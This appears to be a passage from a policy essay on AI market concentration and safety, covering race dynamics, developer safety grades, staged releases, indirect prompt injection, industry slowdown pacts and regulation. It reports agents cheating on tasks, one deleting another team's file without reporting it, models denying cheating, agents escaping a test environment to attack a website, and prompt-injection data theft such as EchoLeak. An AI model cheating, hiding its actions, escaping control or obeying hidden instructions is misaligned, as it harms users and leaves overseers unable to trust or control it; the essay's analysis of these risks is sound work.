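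*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led human participants to develop AI less safely in a simulated race. This suggests that companies trailing an entrenched leader could still be reckless, although the simulation leaves out the lawyers, investors and engineers who affect decisions at a real company.

Other researchers think the size of the danger may not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who lose so much by coming second, and share the catastrophe so widely, that they deploy early however large it would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the view behind such models that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country or company that holds back may be acting in its own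 interest.

Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them is careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of releasing something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. The article cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Entrenchment among consumers would not necessarily remove such projects, since a laboratory can train a dangerous model without any users.

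Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that developers have reason to understate risks and release models quickly because they expect the market to end up with one or a few winners. They propose sending each request to whichever of many specialised models suits it, with other models as judges. Several of them work for Martian, a company with a commercial interest in this approach.

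One safety argument for having several competing models rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If three models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The models' mistakes are probably not independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Even so, comparing their answers could provide a check that a market with one dominant model would lack.

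### Safety records by developer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest comparison of developers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, the companies' survey answers, and other evidence up to 3 June 2026. The scores use the American grade scale, on which a C is 2 and an A is 4. "Existential safety" covers preparations for AI that could escape human control.

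| Developer | Does the company own an older consumer platform? | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | No | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F |
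| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | F |

The four platform owners average 1.21 and the other five companies average 1.32, a small difference. Among the five American companies, the platform owners average 1.33 and the two independent developers average 2.47. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the comparison includes DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which are smaller and operate under different laws.

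Even the gap among the American companies could be due to chance. If owning a platform had no effect on the five companies' scores, the two without one would still rank first and second one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both founded with safety as a stated purpose, which could explain their scores just as well as their not owning a search engine or social network. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, although both owned the same kinds of product throughout.

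The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power and the use of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic scored in between. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions about a model's training data than consumers do.

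Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, cheats to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Each model faced 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

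| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and platform owners made the two that cheated most. But a company's choices about a particular model seem to matter more than which other products it owns. Google's models are 55 percentage points apart, while its best model in the table is only 7 points from OpenAI's. The estimates are also imprecise. Gray Swan's range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private tests to developers but pays for the public ones itself.

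Other tests give different rankings. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported the results of giving hacking tasks to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子 2026, *最新安全评估报告*), and both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models. Google's newest models did well on a different Gray Swan test, which measured resistance to hidden instructions.

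The change in OpenAI's position between July and December is consistent with developers competing on safety. Also in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so the company had a strong reason to reduce cheating. However, the two tests used different tasks and models, so the improvement may be smaller than the rankings suggest.

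More editions of these indexes would not fully solve the problem, because the same few companies would appear in each one. Following one company as it connects its assistant to more products would be more informative, because it could show whether the company starts to test new models for a shorter time or report fewer results. Regulators could also ask platform owners for records of how they tested the same model in a standalone app and inside an email service.

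### Releasing a model into products people already use

A platform owner can put a new model in front of people who only wanted to search the web or read their email. Many of them will not have chosen an AI product and may not know that the model has changed.

Tests before release can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If a billion people then use the model once each, the fault affects about 10,000 of them. Releasing the model first to 1% of users would produce about 100 cases and give the company time to withdraw the model. Even a fault that affects ordinary conversations can survive testing and reach all users, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o.

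Scale also helps a company find and fix faults. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see complaints quickly and change the model for everyone within hours, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies. A platform owner's size is therefore most dangerous when it releases a model to everyone at once, and regulators could require staged releases without breaking up any company.

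Concentration can also cause separate products to share a fault. Apple plans to base its new Siri on a version of Gemini, so a weakness in Google's underlying model could affect both iPhone and Android users. Apple's own training and checks might remove some weaknesses, but customers who switched phones to avoid a fault might still encounter it.

### Hidden instructions in emails

The hidden instructions that make it risky to open Android to rival assistants also threaten any assistant that reads emails or web pages. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls this attack "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker never communicates with the assistant directly.

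An assistant is most dangerous when it can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages, and cross-product data integration gives it all three abilities. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could use the flaw to extract data without the user clicking on anything.

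The same article reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for its GPT-6 Sol model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones. The difference matters because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If 2.87% of hidden instructions succeeded and each attempt were independent, 25 emails would give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a similar one, but attackers can also learn from failures and change their approach.

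An independent assistant is also vulnerable to malicious emails once its user connects it to a mailbox. Google can filter these emails before they reach Gemini because it runs the email service, while OpenAI has to rely on Google's filter and its own model. Integration can therefore make each user safer, even though a platform owner can expose more people to the same flaw by switching on a feature. The simplest protection is for the assistant to ask the user before it sends data to anyone new, although people who see such requests every day may stop reading them.

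### Agreeing to slow down

Coordination is easier among a few companies, and in 2026 the leading developers began to propose it. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported on 12 September that OpenAI's chief executive wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, also called for slower development that month. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to coordination, including competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

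On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

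Agreements between companies to improve their products more slowly are risky under competition law because they may harm customers. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Its theory is that subscribers could lose out because they would pay the same price each month but wait longer for a better model.

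Developers have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Gan thinks existing law leaves more room for cooperation. The US Department of Justice weighs the harms and benefits of qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting rather than assuming they are illegal, so a safety standard could be lawful where an agreement on prices would not be.

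A capability limit would also affect entrenchment, because a newcomer without a platform can overtake an established company mainly by building a better model, and the limit would remove that route while it applied. Companies at the limit would compete on price, distribution and personal context, where platform owners are strongest. A limit could still be right if the danger is serious, but this effect strengthens the case for combining it with interoperability rules. The leading companies would also be less likely to design the limit to suit themselves if a government set it itself after hearing from companies that are not at the frontier.

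### Safeguards that depend on rivals

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain levels of danger, and some now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

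Gan's model gives a reason for such clauses. If one of three developers slows to the pace that would be best for the whole industry, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power devoted to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed. A company that pauses alone therefore bears the full commercial cost but achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

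Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor has done so can trigger one another. If one company lowers its safeguards because a competitor has, a third can cite both, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all. Each company also judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are "comparable" to its own. The clauses would be safer if an outside body had to confirm that a rival had released a system without comparable safeguards, and if the company had to publish its reasons before changing anything. These claims would be easier to check if there were fewer developers, but each company's decision would then affect a larger part of the market.

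### Supervising a few large companies

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company will set up internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not require companies to publish the audits or limit how fast they develop AI.

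Gan's model suggests that audits can help, but only to a limited extent if developers keep racing. If every developer raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if developers didn't respond by putting more into research too. If they also agree on a pace, it falls to 4%. Gan does not measure how well the audits would work.

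State laws in the United States are binding but narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish their safety frameworks, and both they and smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has a similar revenue threshold, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

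A revenue threshold keeps the law from adding to the leaders' advantage. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.01% if it earns $100 billion. But a small company can still release a dangerous model, particularly if it copies a leader's methods cheaply. A law could address this by basing testing requirements on what a model can do and paperwork on the company's size.

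A regulator that supervises only a few companies can know each of them well, but it also becomes dependent on them. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, and the government has become a customer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use and sought defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026. Officials may hesitate to punish one of three or four suppliers of a technology their armed forces use. Companies can also gain formal powers over rivals, as Google will when it helps certify other assistants on Android.

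Platform owners are in some ways easier to discipline than independent developers. Google and Meta earn most of their money from products that regulators already supervise, and the EU can fine them a percentage of their worldwide turnover for misconduct in any of those products. But they have lobbied for longer and have more money to spend on appeals that can last for years.
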